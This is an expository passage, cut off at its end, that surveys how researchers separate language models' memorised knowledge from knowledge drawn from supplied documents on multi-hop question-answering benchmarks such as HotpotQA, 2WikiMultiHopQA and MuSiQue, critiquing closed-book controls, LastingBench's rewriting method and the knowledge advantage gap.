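# Whether language models answer multi-hop questions from memory or from supplied documents

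## What a multi-hop question is and where its answer can come from

A multi-hop question is one that can be answered only by combining two or more facts. For example, "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" does not name the director, so answering it takes both the fact that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and the fact that he was born in Cincinnati. Researchers put such questions to language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, because the questions seem to test reasoning as well as knowledge.

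The model can get each fact from its training or from a supplied document that states it. A reader can't tell from the answer "Cincinnati" which source the model used for each fact.

Each fact-to-fact step in the chain is a hop. The unnamed person, place or thing that links one hop to the next, here Spielberg, is the bridge entity. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) explained the term in *HotpotQA*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with reference answers) built on Wikipedia. Their example, which has the same structure, asks for the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter, so the bridge entity is Thom Yorke. Some multi-hop questions have no bridge entity. To say whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams, a system looks up how many teams each played for and compares the two numbers.

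Researchers define a "hop" in different ways. According to Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, some count moves between documents and others count moves between sections of one long document. Their own definition requires at least two supporting "contexts" that together entail the answer, where a context can be a sentence, a document or an image. Counting documents and counting facts can give different totals. For example, an article that mentions "the Cincinnati-born director Steven Spielberg" in its paragraph on *Jaws* supplies both facts needed to answer where the film's director was born, but it is only one document. For tracing where an answer came from, the fact is the better unit, since a model may have learned one fact in a document and not the other.

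### Memory and context

Parametric knowledge, or memory, is the information a model can produce from its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) without a document to read. Contextual knowledge, or context, is the information in the prompt, the text the model receives when it answers. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction. They acknowledge that "knowledge" may be too human a word for a network that predicts pieces of text, but keep it because it is useful.

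A closed-book test gives the model the question and no documents. The name comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the model to a student who must memorise the material before the exam. In an open-book exam, the student may look things up.

Benchmarks usually run the open-book version with the documents already chosen. The documents that contain the needed facts are called gold documents. For the *Jaws* question, these would be the encyclopedia articles on the film and on Spielberg. A distractor is a supplied document or fact that the answer does not need. In one of its two settings, HotpotQA shuffles two gold paragraphs together with eight distractors. The distractors come from searching Wikipedia with the question itself, so they tend to look relevant. For the *Jaws* question, an article on *Jaws 2*, which had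 a different director, would make a good distractor.

Outside benchmarks, nobody marks the gold documents in advance, so the system has to find its own. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their retriever turned the question into a list of numbers, picked the Wikipedia passages whose lists matched it most closely, and passed them with the question to a second network that wrote the answer. That second network also had its own memory, so a RAG system always has both memory and documents available.

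Two scores recur in this literature, both computed only from the final answer string. Exact match (EM) gives credit only if the answer is identical to the reference answer, usually after capitals, punctuation and articles are removed. F1 measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Cincinnati, Ohio" and the model writes "Cincinnati", EM is 0 and F1 is 2/3. EM can be harsh. Roberts and colleagues give the example of "April 15th" being marked wrong when the reference is "April 15".

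### Four routes to Cincinnati

Two hops with two possible sources each make four combinations.

| Who directed *Jaws* | Where Spielberg was born | What happens | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| memory | memory | The model uses no document, even if the prompt contains some | Cincinnati |
| memory | context | The model recalls the director and finds his birthplace in the biography | Cincinnati |
| context | memory | The model finds the director in the film article and recalls his birthplace | Cincinnati |
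| context | context | The model finds both facts in the documents | Cincinnati |

All four routes give the same correct answer because memory and the documents agree that the bridge is Spielberg and that his birthplace is Cincinnati. The number of routes doubles with every hop, so a four-hop question has sixteen.

Some questions can be answered only by one of the two mixed routes. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, ask for the shape of the planet on which "Z-man" was born. The prompt states that Z-man was born on Earth, and the model has to supply from memory the fact that the Earth is spherical. They call this relation between the sources complementary. The relation is supportive when both sources hold the same fact, conflicting when they disagree, and irrelevant when the supplied text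 has no bearing on the question. The *Jaws* question with both gold documents is a supportive case, so the answer doesn't show which source the model used.

A model can also reach a correct answer in ways the table doesn't list. *Jaws* and its director are famous enough that some training text may have contained the question and its answer together, in which case the model needs neither hop. A model may also take a shortcut through the documents. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) showed that people and models could answer many HotpotQA questions in one hop, often because only one paragraph offered an answer of the right type. If only one of the supplied documents mentions a birthplace, a model can easily pick "Cincinnati" without establishing who directed the film.

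So an accuracy score is a sum with hidden terms. Write M for memory and C for context, and let each term be the share of all questions that the model got right by that route:

$A = a_{MM} + a_{MC} + a_{CM} + a_{CC} + a_{other}$

A benchmark measures A. A model could score 80% by recalling every fact from its weights, by reading every fact from the supplied documents, or by any mix of the two. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the estimate of A more precise but would not help determine the five terms.

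Checking the answer against the documents does not show where it came from either. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) counts output as contextual if the supplied text entails it and as parametric otherwise. This behavioural definition works well for finding material the documents could not have provided. But with both gold documents in the prompt, "Cincinnati" counts as contextual even if the model would have written it without them. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a study of geographic questions, similarly separates faithfulness to supplied context from correctness about the world.

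What would separate the routes is a change to the set-up that affects one source and leaves the other alone, followed by a look at whether the answer moves. Researchers use six such interventions:

- Remove: ask the question with no documents at all.
- Rename: replace the real names in the question and documents with invented ones, so that memory of the real ones is no use.
- Withhold: leave out one needed document and keep the rest.
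- Contradict: edit a document so that it disagrees with what the model remembers.
- Instruct: tell the model to use only the documents, or only its own knowledge.
- Inspect: examine or alter the model's internal computation as it answers.

A document edited to contradict a model's memory is called a counterfactual document, and the disagreement it creates is called a knowledge conflict. In an example from Neeman and colleagues, the question is which country borders both Belarus and Romania. The original passage listed Ukraine's neighbours, and the edited version presents the same list as Brazil's neighbours. An answer of "Brazil" can only have come from the passage, while "Ukraine" suggests that the model answered from memory.

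### Could, did and should

Discussions of memory and context often confuse three questions: whether a model could have answered from memory, whether it did, and whether it should have. The first two require different evidence, and the third is not an empirical question.

A closed-book test is the natural way to find out whether a model could answer from memory, but its results can mislead. A right answer may be a lucky guess, especially if the question is yes-or-no, and a model may answer wrongly even though its weights hold the fact. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) starts from the observation that standard prompting often fails to bring out such facts, and that a fact may be easier to reach in one language than in another. A model may also know each fact in a chain but fail to join them without help. For example, it may correctly name the director of *Jaws* and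 give Spielberg's birthplace, yet fail when asked where the director of *Jaws* was born.

Researchers have tightened the test in several ways. Cheng and colleagues ask the model about each fact beforehand and discard those it gets wrong. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, require the model to take the same position under several rewordings of the question and also to reject the opposing answer. They treat the result as a lower bound on what the model knows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the External and Parametric Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*, train chosen facts into the model rather than infer what it already knows, though they note that a model can fit its training text without being able to produce the facts flexibly afterwards.

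Suppose a model passes the closed-book test on *Jaws* and then answers correctly with both articles in the prompt. Its memory was enough to answer the question, but it may still have used the articles. Whether it did answer from memory depends on what caused the second answer. Closed-book accuracy is so easy to measure that probably the easiest mistake here is to infer from it that the model did answer from memory, when it only shows that the model could have.

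Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that says Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer and attached a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, so they count a citation as faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A reader can check the first two conditions by reading, but checking the third requires an experiment.

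The same caution applies to chain-of-thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. A model can write "The film article names Steven Spielberg as director" even if it didn't get his name from the article. The source a model uses can also change from one run to the next, because models usually sample their words with some randomness.

Whether the model should use its memory depends on the job. Suppose the prompt for the *Jaws* question includes the film article but not Spielberg's biography, and the model correctly answers "Cincinnati". *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) would count this as a fault, because its standard is that a model should answer when the supplied evidence is sufficient and otherwise abstain, for instance by saying "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues would count it as a success. They distinguish four scenarios: the documents are enough alone,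 memory has to be enough alone, the model has to fill gaps in the documents from memory, or neither source has the answer. This example is the third scenario, and they reserve refusal for the fourth. The two standards suit different products, and scores computed under them aren't interchangeable.

Some products must derive every answer from the supplied text and disregard the model's memory. *OCC-RAG* (2026) concerns systems of this kind. Sun and colleagues object that most earlier research assumed, without saying so, that this behaviour was right for every task. They observe that copying a sentence from a passage takes almost no background knowledge, while reviewing a scientific literature requires combining what one already knows with newer papers.

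Developers have begun to state how their models should treat supplied documents. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to use good judgment about documents and search results, such as placing reasonable trust in a well-established programming tool and being sceptical of unreliable websites. This policy is sensible but hard to test, because it sets no fixed priority between memory and documents. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, so a stated policy is not evidence of what a model did. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) lists when context should override memory among the field's open questions.

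### Why the balance matters

A model's memory goes out of date. This doesn't affect the *Jaws* question, because neither of its facts will ever change, but it does affect the question of who is president of the United States, which Neeman and colleagues mention. A two-hop version asks where the president was born. If the model's first hop returns a former president, it will give that person's birthplace, even if its second hop is accurate. Correcting the weights is hard, and Roberts and colleagues noted that their approach offered no explicit way to update or delete a fact. An index of documents is much easier to fix because an operator can replace it as the world changes, which Lewis and colleagues gave as a reason for adding one.

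Documents can be wrong too, or can disagree with one another. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google search for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album that returned results suggesting June 2003, July 2011 and the end of the 2010s. A model that always follows its context has no way to choose among these. The model's memory might serve as a check if it is accurate, but a system that relies too heavily on either source will repeat that source's mistakes.

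The balance also affects what benchmark scores mean. 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, which is also common training material, and contamination (the presence of benchmark questions or their source texts in a model's training data) lets a model score well by recall. Augenstein makes this complaint about benchmarks in general. A high multi-hop score is therefore weaker evidence than people assume that a model can reason over material it is given. If two models both score 80%, one mostly from memory and the other mostly from the supplied documents, only the second has shown the skill needed to answer questions about a company's private records.

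Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, turn the worry into a quantity. Their knowledge advantage gap is the score on questions about real entities minus the score on matched questions about invented ones:

$KA = P_R - P_S$

If a model scored 80 on the real version and 60 on the invented one, its gap would be 20 points. Matching the two versions makes this gap useful, because a low score on invented entities alone could mean either that the chain was too hard or that the model lacked background knowledge it normally relies on.

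## 2WikiMultiHopQA and similar tests, with and without their documents

Removing the documents is the easiest of the six interventions because it requires no editing and no access to a model's internals. Researchers have tried it on benchmarks including 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. These benchmarks differ in how they were built, which affects how well a model can score on each without the documents.

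### How 2WikiMultiHopQA turns a database into questions

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA. The "2Wiki" stands for Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, property and object. For example, the triple (*La La Land*, distributor, Summit Entertainment) ends with the entity that starts the triple (Summit Entertainment, founded by, Bernd Eichinger), so the two form a two-hop chain with Summit Entertainment as the bridge entity. The dataset takes these chains from Wikidata and the text that a model has to read from Wikipedia.

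A program makes a question from such a chain in six steps:

1. It picks an entity at random, here *La La Land*, looks up its facts in Wikidata, and keeps those whose property is on a predefined list.
2. It does the same for each object it finds, here Summit Entertainment, which gives chains of two facts.
3. It fetches the opening summaries of the Wikipedia articles on the first entity and on the bridge entity.
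4. It keeps the chain only if the first summary mentions the bridge entity, the second mentions the answer, and the first does not mention the answer.
5. It fills in a hand-written template to make the question. With the question it stores the answer, the two summaries, the sentences that contain the facts, and the two triples.
6. It adds eight distractors. To find them, it retrieves the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs that most resemble the question, keeps the top eight that concern the same types of entity as the gold paragraphs, and shuffles all ten together.

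Step 4 rules out the shortcut from the *Jaws* example, in which one article gives both the director and his birthplace. Ho and colleagues also discarded chains with more than one right answer, such as those that start from a film with two directors.

The benchmark has 192,606 questions of four types.

| Type | Questions | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 86,979 | Follow two facts in a row | Who is the founder of the company that distributed *La La Land*? (Bernd Eichinger) |
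| Comparison | 57,989 | Compare one property of two entities | Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln? (Lincoln) |
| Bridge-comparison | 40,160 | Find two bridge entities, then compare them | Which movie has the director born first, *La La Land* or *Tenet*? (*Tenet*) |
| Inference | 7,478 | Follow two facts that the question expresses as one relation | Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln? (James Hanks) |

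The inference questions come from 28 logical rules, for example that a mother's father is a maternal grandfather. Ho and colleagues made the comparison templates by replacing the names in HotpotQA comparison questions with slots. Bridge-comparison questions need four gold paragraphs, two about films and two about directors, so they get six distractors instead of eight.

HotpotQA already marked the sentences that a reader needs. The triples, which Ho and colleagues call evidence, also spell out the chain, so a system can be graded on the chain it followed as well as on its answer. Their baseline system gave exactly the right answer to 36.5% of the test questions but the exact set of triples for only 1.1%. They suspect that naming differences explain much of the low triple score, because Wikidata can list one person under several names. Graduate students matched the triples exactly only 58%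 of the time, compared with 81% for the answers. Even so, the gap suggests that a system can get many answers right without being able to state the chain.

To divide the questions, Ho and colleagues ran a single-hop model on all of them. The 154,878 it solved (80%) went into the training set. They split the remaining 37,728 evenly into a harder training portion, a development set and a test set, so the questions later studies use for testing are ones this model got wrong. They also compared benchmarks using a single-hop version of BERT, a language model from 2018, which scored 55.9 F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 64.6 on HotpotQA. They conclude that many of their questions require several hops. This seems fair, though 55.9 is still high for a model designed to answer single-hop questions.

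The program checks that the answer appears in the right summary, but not that the summary states the fact, so the documents sometimes don't support the answer. For example, Wikidata records that Rakel Dink's spouse is Hrant Dink, but the Wikipedia sentence that the program matched to this fact states only that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation. A model that answers "Hrant Dink" gets full marks, even though it has either remembered the marriage or guessed it from the surname. Ho and colleagues filtered out most such cases and then found 8 mismatches in a random sample of 100 training questions.

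These safeguards control only what the documents contain, not what a model learned in training. The text comes from a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 January 2020, so the training data of any later model trained on Wikipedia probably includes the answers.

### HotpotQA and MuSiQue

Crowdworkers wrote the questions in HotpotQA (2018), while 2WikiMultiHopQA used templates. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) reports that HotpotQA has 90,447 training questions and 7,405 each for development and testing. Each HotpotQA question needs two gold paragraphs, while 2WikiMultiHopQA questions need two to four. HotpotQA also has a harder setting, fullwiki, in which the system must search Wikipedia for itself.

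Human-written questions sound more natural, but nothing like step 4 guarded them against shortcuts. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that nearly 61% of HotpotQA questions need only one hop. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) provides weaker evidence of shortcuts. Its retrieval system first searches with the whole question and splits it into smaller ones only if the retrieved passages don't answer it. It had to split 48.6% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 45.2% of MuSiQue questions, but only 10.7% of HotpotQA questions. The evidence is weaker because a single search can also succeed by finding both gold paragraphs at once.

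MuSiQue (2022), by Trivedi and colleagues, joins existing single-hop questions so that the answer to one becomes the subject of the next, for two to four hops. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026), by Wei, Huang and colleagues, gives the example of a MuSiQue question that asks who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The question combines "Who published *The North Star*?" (Frederick Douglass) with "Who married Frederick Douglass?" (Helen Pitts Douglass). According to *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), MuSiQue supplies the sub-questions, intermediate answers and supporting paragraphs for every hop.

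This design blocks single-document shortcuts in two ways. First, the hops depend tightly on each other. Nobody can look up the wife until they know who the publisher was, and the full question never names him. Second, MuSiQue includes unanswerable questions, whose paragraphs lack information the chain needs. If the paragraph on *The North Star* is missing, a model that looks for any mention of a marriage will still answer "Helen Pitts Douglass", which is wrong because the supplied text no longer supports it. Many studies use MuSiQue-Ans, a version without the unanswerable questions, and so lose the second protection.

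Joining questions automatically can produce faulty multi-hop questions, because two questions can share a name but refer to different people or places. Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026), in *GRASP*, inspected 50 MuSiQue questions that their system got wrong and attributed six of the errors to the benchmark. One chain linked questions about Atlanta, Georgia, and Atlanta, Michigan, and another linked questions about the painter Francis Bacon and the philosopher of the same name. The system was marked wrong because it distinguished between them.

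Neither protection stops a model from answering from memory if it learned in training who Frederick Douglass was and whom he married. MuSiQue's questions are also public and fixed, so later models may have trained on them.

### Scores without documents

In *LASTINGBENCH*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) aimed to measure how much models rely on memory to answer such benchmarks, and then to repair the benchmarks. They took their questions from LongBench, a collection of long-document tests that includes versions of all three benchmarks. In their first experiment, they gave models the questions without the documents. Kim and colleagues and Jenkins and colleagues ran similar controls on samples of 1,000 questions per benchmark. The table shows selected results as the percentage of answers that matched the reference.

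| Model | Tested by | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba) | Fang and colleagues | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | Fang and colleagues | 28 | 26 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | Fang and colleagues | 23 | 37 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | Fang and colleagues | 33 | 39 | 17 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Fang and colleagues | 35 | 41 | 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | Kim and colleagues | 23.1 | 29.4 | 13.1 |
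| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Kim and colleagues | – | – | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | Jenkins and colleagues | 39.6 | 39.5 | 17.8 |

Every model scores lowest on MuSiQue. Fang and colleagues offer two reasons: it is newer, so fewer copies had time to enter training data, and its hops are more tightly connected. Longer chains may also be harder to complete from memory. Nearly half of the MuSiQue questions in the sample that Wei and colleagues used had three or four hops.

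Stronger models seem to know more of the answers. The cleanest comparison is on MuSiQue, where the same team ran the same control on both models and GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4o-mini. In Fang and colleagues' closed-book tests, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B scored within two points of each other on all three benchmarks, which doesn't support their claim that newer models such as Qwen3 show much more leakage than their predecessors. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are no longer among the strongest models, so current closed-book scores are probably higher than any in the table.

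Small differences between rows mean little, for three reasons.

First, the samples are small. The LongBench versions have 200 questions each, so even if Fang and colleagues used all of them, a score of 35% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

The second is scoring. Fang and colleagues say they report exact match (EM), but it can't be the usual kind. An answer identical to the reference has an F1 of 1, so average F1 can never be lower than average EM. Yet for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, they report 23% F1 and 63% EM on 2WikiMultiHopQA with documents. They probably gave credit whenever the reference appeared somewhere in the answer. That is more lenient, and if the check matches characters rather than whole words, "I don't know" would be marked correct when the reference is "no", because "know" contains "no".

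The third is the prompt. Wei and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini without documents, and they counted an answer as right if it contained the reference. This is more lenient than the exact match that Kim and colleagues used, yet Wei and colleagues found a lower MuSiQue score, 7.8% compared with 13.1%.

### How much of the score could be guessing

Many 2WikiMultiHopQA questions offer a choice of two answers, such as yes or no, or two films like *La La Land* and *Tenet*. A model can get about half of these right by guessing.

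Wei and colleagues give the number of questions of each type in their sample of 1,000: 244 comparison and 235 bridge-comparison. If all of these had two possible answers, and a model guessed blindly on them and got everything else wrong, its expected score would be

$\frac{244 + 235}{1000} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.24$

This is only an illustration, and it doesn't apply directly to LastingBench, which used a different sample. It fits the control by Kim and colleagues better, because they probably used the same 1,000 questions as Wei and colleagues. Both groups followed the selection used for an earlier system. GPT-4o-mini scored 23.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA in that control, so guessing alone could account for its whole score.

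Guessing alone can't explain the score of Gemini 3 Flash, which got 39.6% on what is probably the same sample. But the same overall score could come from very different results on each question type. If the model guessed blindly on all the two-way questions, it must have answered about 30% of the remaining 521 correctly, which would take real knowledge. Or it could have got 83% of the two-way questions right and none of the others. Reporting closed-book scores by question type would resolve this without further testing.

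The same calculation gives about 9% for HotpotQA, where 189 of the 1,000 sampled questions were comparisons, and almost nothing for MuSiQue, where the answer is normally a name, date or place. This makes raw comparisons between benchmarks misleading. Without documents, GPT-4o-mini scores higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA (23.1%) than on MuSiQue (13.1%), but the order reverses after adjusting for guessing.

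Guessing by coin flip would score 24%, but a real model can do worse. It may decline to answer, or it may have biases that lower its score on this benchmark. The development and test questions are the ones that a single-hop model got wrong, so where that model had a consistent bias, the remaining questions tend to have the opposite answer. This may be why the baseline system in Ho and colleagues' paper correctly answered only 26.5% of comparison questions and 18.5% of bridge-comparison questions, even though it had the documents.

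A newer benchmark, *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the answer format can affect scores. It extends two-hop MuSiQue questions to four hops, including one that needs arithmetic, and tests models on them, apparently without documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, answering directly, got 49.2% right when it chose among four options and 22.9% when it had to write the answer itself. A model that could answer 22.9% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would score about 42% on the four-option version, so luck could explain most of the difference between the two formats.

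### Rephrased and contradictory questions

Fang and colleagues also ran two tests with the documents supplied. In one, GPT-4o reworded each question without changing its meaning. They reasoned that a model should do about as well as before if it understands the documents, but may fail to recognise the question if it has memorised the test item. The table compares their results on 2WikiMultiHopQA with the same models' scores without documents, all in per cent.

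| Model | No documents | Documents, original wording | Documents, new wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 83 | 50 | −33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28 | 83 | 58 | −25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33 | 72 | 67 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 30 | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | 49 | 52 | +3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28 | 61 | 65 | +4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 23 | 60 | 70 | +10 |
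| Phi-4 | 35 | 63 | 80 | +17 |

Fang and colleagues interpret the sharp drops for the two Qwen3 models as a sign of memorisation, but the other results in the table make this hard to accept.

Four of the nine models improved, and forgetting a memorised item can't raise a score, so something about the new wording must have helped them. The templates produce some awkward questions, such as "Which film whose director is younger", and GPT-4o may have made them clearer. But rewording can also make a question harder or slightly change its meaning, so a lower score doesn't imply memorisation.

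The drops in score also don't match the closed-book scores. GPT-4o and Phi-4 answered the most questions without documents, and neither lost anything. Qwen3-8B lost 33 points, although it could answer only 27% of the questions from memory in their original wording. Even if the new wording had made it forget all of those answers, and it had found none of them in the documents, it would have lost only 27 points. The documents might help the model remember the test item, so that it recalls more with them than without, but this would need separate evidence. A change in how the Qwen3 models laid out their answers, combined with the unusual scoring, seems at least as likely an explanation.

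The HotpotQA results fit the memorisation account better. Seven of the nine models scored lower, by 3 to 12 points, and GPT-4o had one of the largest drops. But with 200 questions, many of these changes are small enough to be noise. A better test for memorised items would be to reword the questions and ask them without documents, so that the model can answer only from memory.

In the other test, GPT-4o rewrote each question so that its meaning contradicted the original, and the models could reply "I don't know". Fang and colleagues counted how often a model still gave the original answer, and interpreted a high rate as heavy reliance on memory. On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer 40% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 37%, GPT-4o 18% and DeepSeek-V3 13%.

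But the prompt still included the original documents, which contained the original answer. If the *Jaws* question asked where the director was not born, a model that overlooked the "not" would answer "Cincinnati," the only birthplace in the documents, even if it remembered nothing about Spielberg. Careless reading seems to explain the results better than memory does. Of the eight models tested, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest closed-book scores on HotpotQA, so they had the most to remember, yet they gave the original answer least often.

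### Rewriting the documents

The second half of LastingBench describes a repair that uses counterfactual documents. If a model may have memorised Dubai as the answer, the method edits the documents so that the answer becomes, say, Mars.

To decide which questions needed repair, Fang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They flagged a question if the model passed the closed-book test, failed on the reworded question, or gave the original answer to the contradictory one. This flagged 81% of 2WikiMultiHopQA, 71% of HotpotQA and 61% of MuSiQue. As written, their algorithm counts any wrong answer to a reworded question as leakage, even if the model would also have got the original wrong. The figures are therefore not estimates of contamination, because a question can be flagged just for being too hard.

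For each flagged question, a reasoning model answers step by step and copies out the sentences it relied on. The method uses this output to search the documents for the most similar passages, and checks that those passages alone are enough to answer the question. Another prompt then asks a model to invent a plausible but false answer and to change the passages to support it. The method produces several such rewrites and chooses among them by perplexity (PPL), a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For a question $q$ and a rewritten passage $C$, it computes

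$CPPL = PPL(q) - PPL(q \mid C)$

and keeps the rewrite with the highest value. Fang and colleagues say that a higher value means a stronger contradiction of what the model knows. That is doubtful. The first term is the same for every rewrite of a given question, so the rule picks whichever passage makes the question easiest to predict. This favours passages that fit the question closely, and they need not be the ones that clash most with memory.

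Scores fell for most models. GPT-4o went from 72% to 55% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 69% to 45% on HotpotQA and from 51% to 39% on MuSiQue. DeepSeek-V3 lost 30 points on HotpotQA, and Qwen3-32B lost 30 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On MuSiQue, however, five of the eleven models improved, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 23% to 33%. The rewriting model was instructed to make its edited sentences sufficient to answer the question, so some edits may have stated the answer more plainly than the original text did.

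The drops may come from models relying on memory or from edits that damaged the documents. If the method changes one passage but misses another that repeats the original fact, the documents contradict each other, and a careful reader might reasonably choose either answer.

Fang and colleagues compared their counterfactual rewriting with a random version, in which a model makes up an arbitrary new answer and changes the evidence to match. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o fell from 69% to 49% with random rewriting and to 45% with the full method. Nine of the ten models tested lost at least half as much from random rewriting as from the full method. Llama 3.1 70B was the exception, losing 2 points from random rewriting and 15 from the full method. So the elaborate choice of rewrites adds fairly little for most models. The comparison doesn't show whether memory caused the falls, because a random new answer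 also contradicts memory and can damage the documents in the same way.

The published scores don't show why GPT-4o answers wrongly on the edited documents. A control that rewrites the same sentences without changing the answer would show how much harm the editing does by itself. It would also help to count how many wrong answers were the original ones. Mostly original answers, such as "Dubai", would mean that memory or an unedited passage is responsible, while mostly other answers would probably mean that the model was confused.

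Fang and colleagues also trained four models on the original and rewritten versions of 2WikiMultiHopQA, and found that the rewritten version was harder for all four to fit. They infer that future models will be less likely to memorise it. This benefit may be temporary, because the rewritten benchmark is also public and a model that trains on it for long enough can memorise its answers.

### What success without documents shows

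A model that has no documents may still answer "Lincoln" when asked whether Einstein or Lincoln was born first. It may know roughly when both men lived, it may have seen this exact question, which Ho and colleagues print as an example in their paper, or it may have guessed between the two names. Closed-book scoring marks the answer correct in all three cases.

If a model has memorised the test items, its score is a poor guide to how it would do on other questions, and a fresh set of questions would fix this. If it is relying on general knowledge, fresh questions about equally famous people would not help, because it would know those answers too. Jenkins and colleagues attribute Gemini 3 Flash's HotpotQA score largely to answers that models have absorbed from Wikipedia and from wide circulation of the dataset, without separating the two causes. Replacing the real names with invented ones,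 as SynthWorlds does, prevents the model from relying on either.

With five retrieved passages in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 54.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 57.3% on HotpotQA and 32.8% on MuSiQue, according to figures that Kim and colleagues collected. These scores are 31, 28 and 20 points higher than its closed-book scores, so on at least that share of questions, the model was right with the passages and wrong without them. Even on those questions, the passages may have supplied only one of the hops.

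No comparable conclusion follows about memory, because a model may use the documents every time on questions it can answer either way. Jenkins and colleagues even found that Gemini 3 Flash scored lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA with documents, falling from 39.6% with none to 36.1% after a single round of retrieval. So on at least 35 of the 1,000 questions, it knew or guessed the right answer without documents but gave a wrong one with them. These questions are counterexamples to the rule in LastingBench that a correct closed-book answer indicates reliance on memory when the documents are supplied.

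Kim and colleagues report more direct evidence of a model using memory. Their system answers a question in stages, and before each search it rewrites the next sub-question using what it has found so far. In the *Jaws* example, it should change "Where was the director born?" to "Where was Steven Spielberg born?" only after a retrieved passage has named Spielberg. But when they used GPT-5 for the rewriting, it frequently filled in bridge entities that no retrieved passage had mentioned. The system would then find the biography and take the birthplace from it, so the first hop came from memory and the second from context. Comparing the final answer with the final document would not have revealed this.

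They give no figure for "frequently", which is a pity, because this is one of the few observations of a model using memory while it has documents to search. In response, they ran their main experiments with GPT-4o-mini, which knows less, and argued that its memory should help all the systems they compared about equally, since all of them used the same model. That is reasonable as a first approximation, but a system that has the model rewrite its queries gives memory more chances to help than one that searches once with the question as written.

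Kim and colleagues also tested a stricter version of their system, which had to support each answer with a gold document. It scored 47.6% on 634 MuSiQue questions, against 47.5% for the ordinary version. They take this as evidence that memorisation doesn't explain their results. It shows that the system could nearly always find a suitable document to cite, but a model can remember an answer first and find the document afterwards, as with the citation about Berlin.

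## The same questions about real and invented entities

Renaming the people, places and works in a question keeps a model from answering it from memory. Suppose a researcher takes the *Jaws* question and its two gold documents and changes *Jaws* to *The Salt Line*, Steven Spielberg to Martin Orrel, and Cincinnati to Port Hadley wherever they appear. The question becomes "Where was the director of *The Salt Line* born?" It still has two hops and the documents still contain the answer, but having read about Spielberg or seen the original question in training no longer helps the model.

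The researcher then asks the model both versions of many such questions and subtracts one score from the other. If the text and the reasoning are the same in both, the difference should come from memory.

### What the gap measures

This difference is the knowledge advantage gap, $KA = P_R - P_S$, with R for real entities and S for synthetic (invented) ones. Gu and colleagues compute it separately for each test setting, such as closed-book or with retrieved documents. Subtracting the gap with documents from the closed-book gap gives the part of the advantage that documents remove.

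It is easy to read too much into the gap. Split the real-entity score into the same five shares as before, from $a_{MM}$ to $a_{other}$, with M for memory and C for context. With invented entities, only the all-context route and the shortcuts remain, so the score is $b_{CC} + b_{other}$. The gap is then

$KA = (a_{MM} + a_{MC} + a_{CM}) - (b_{CC} - a_{CC}) + (a_{other} - b_{other})$

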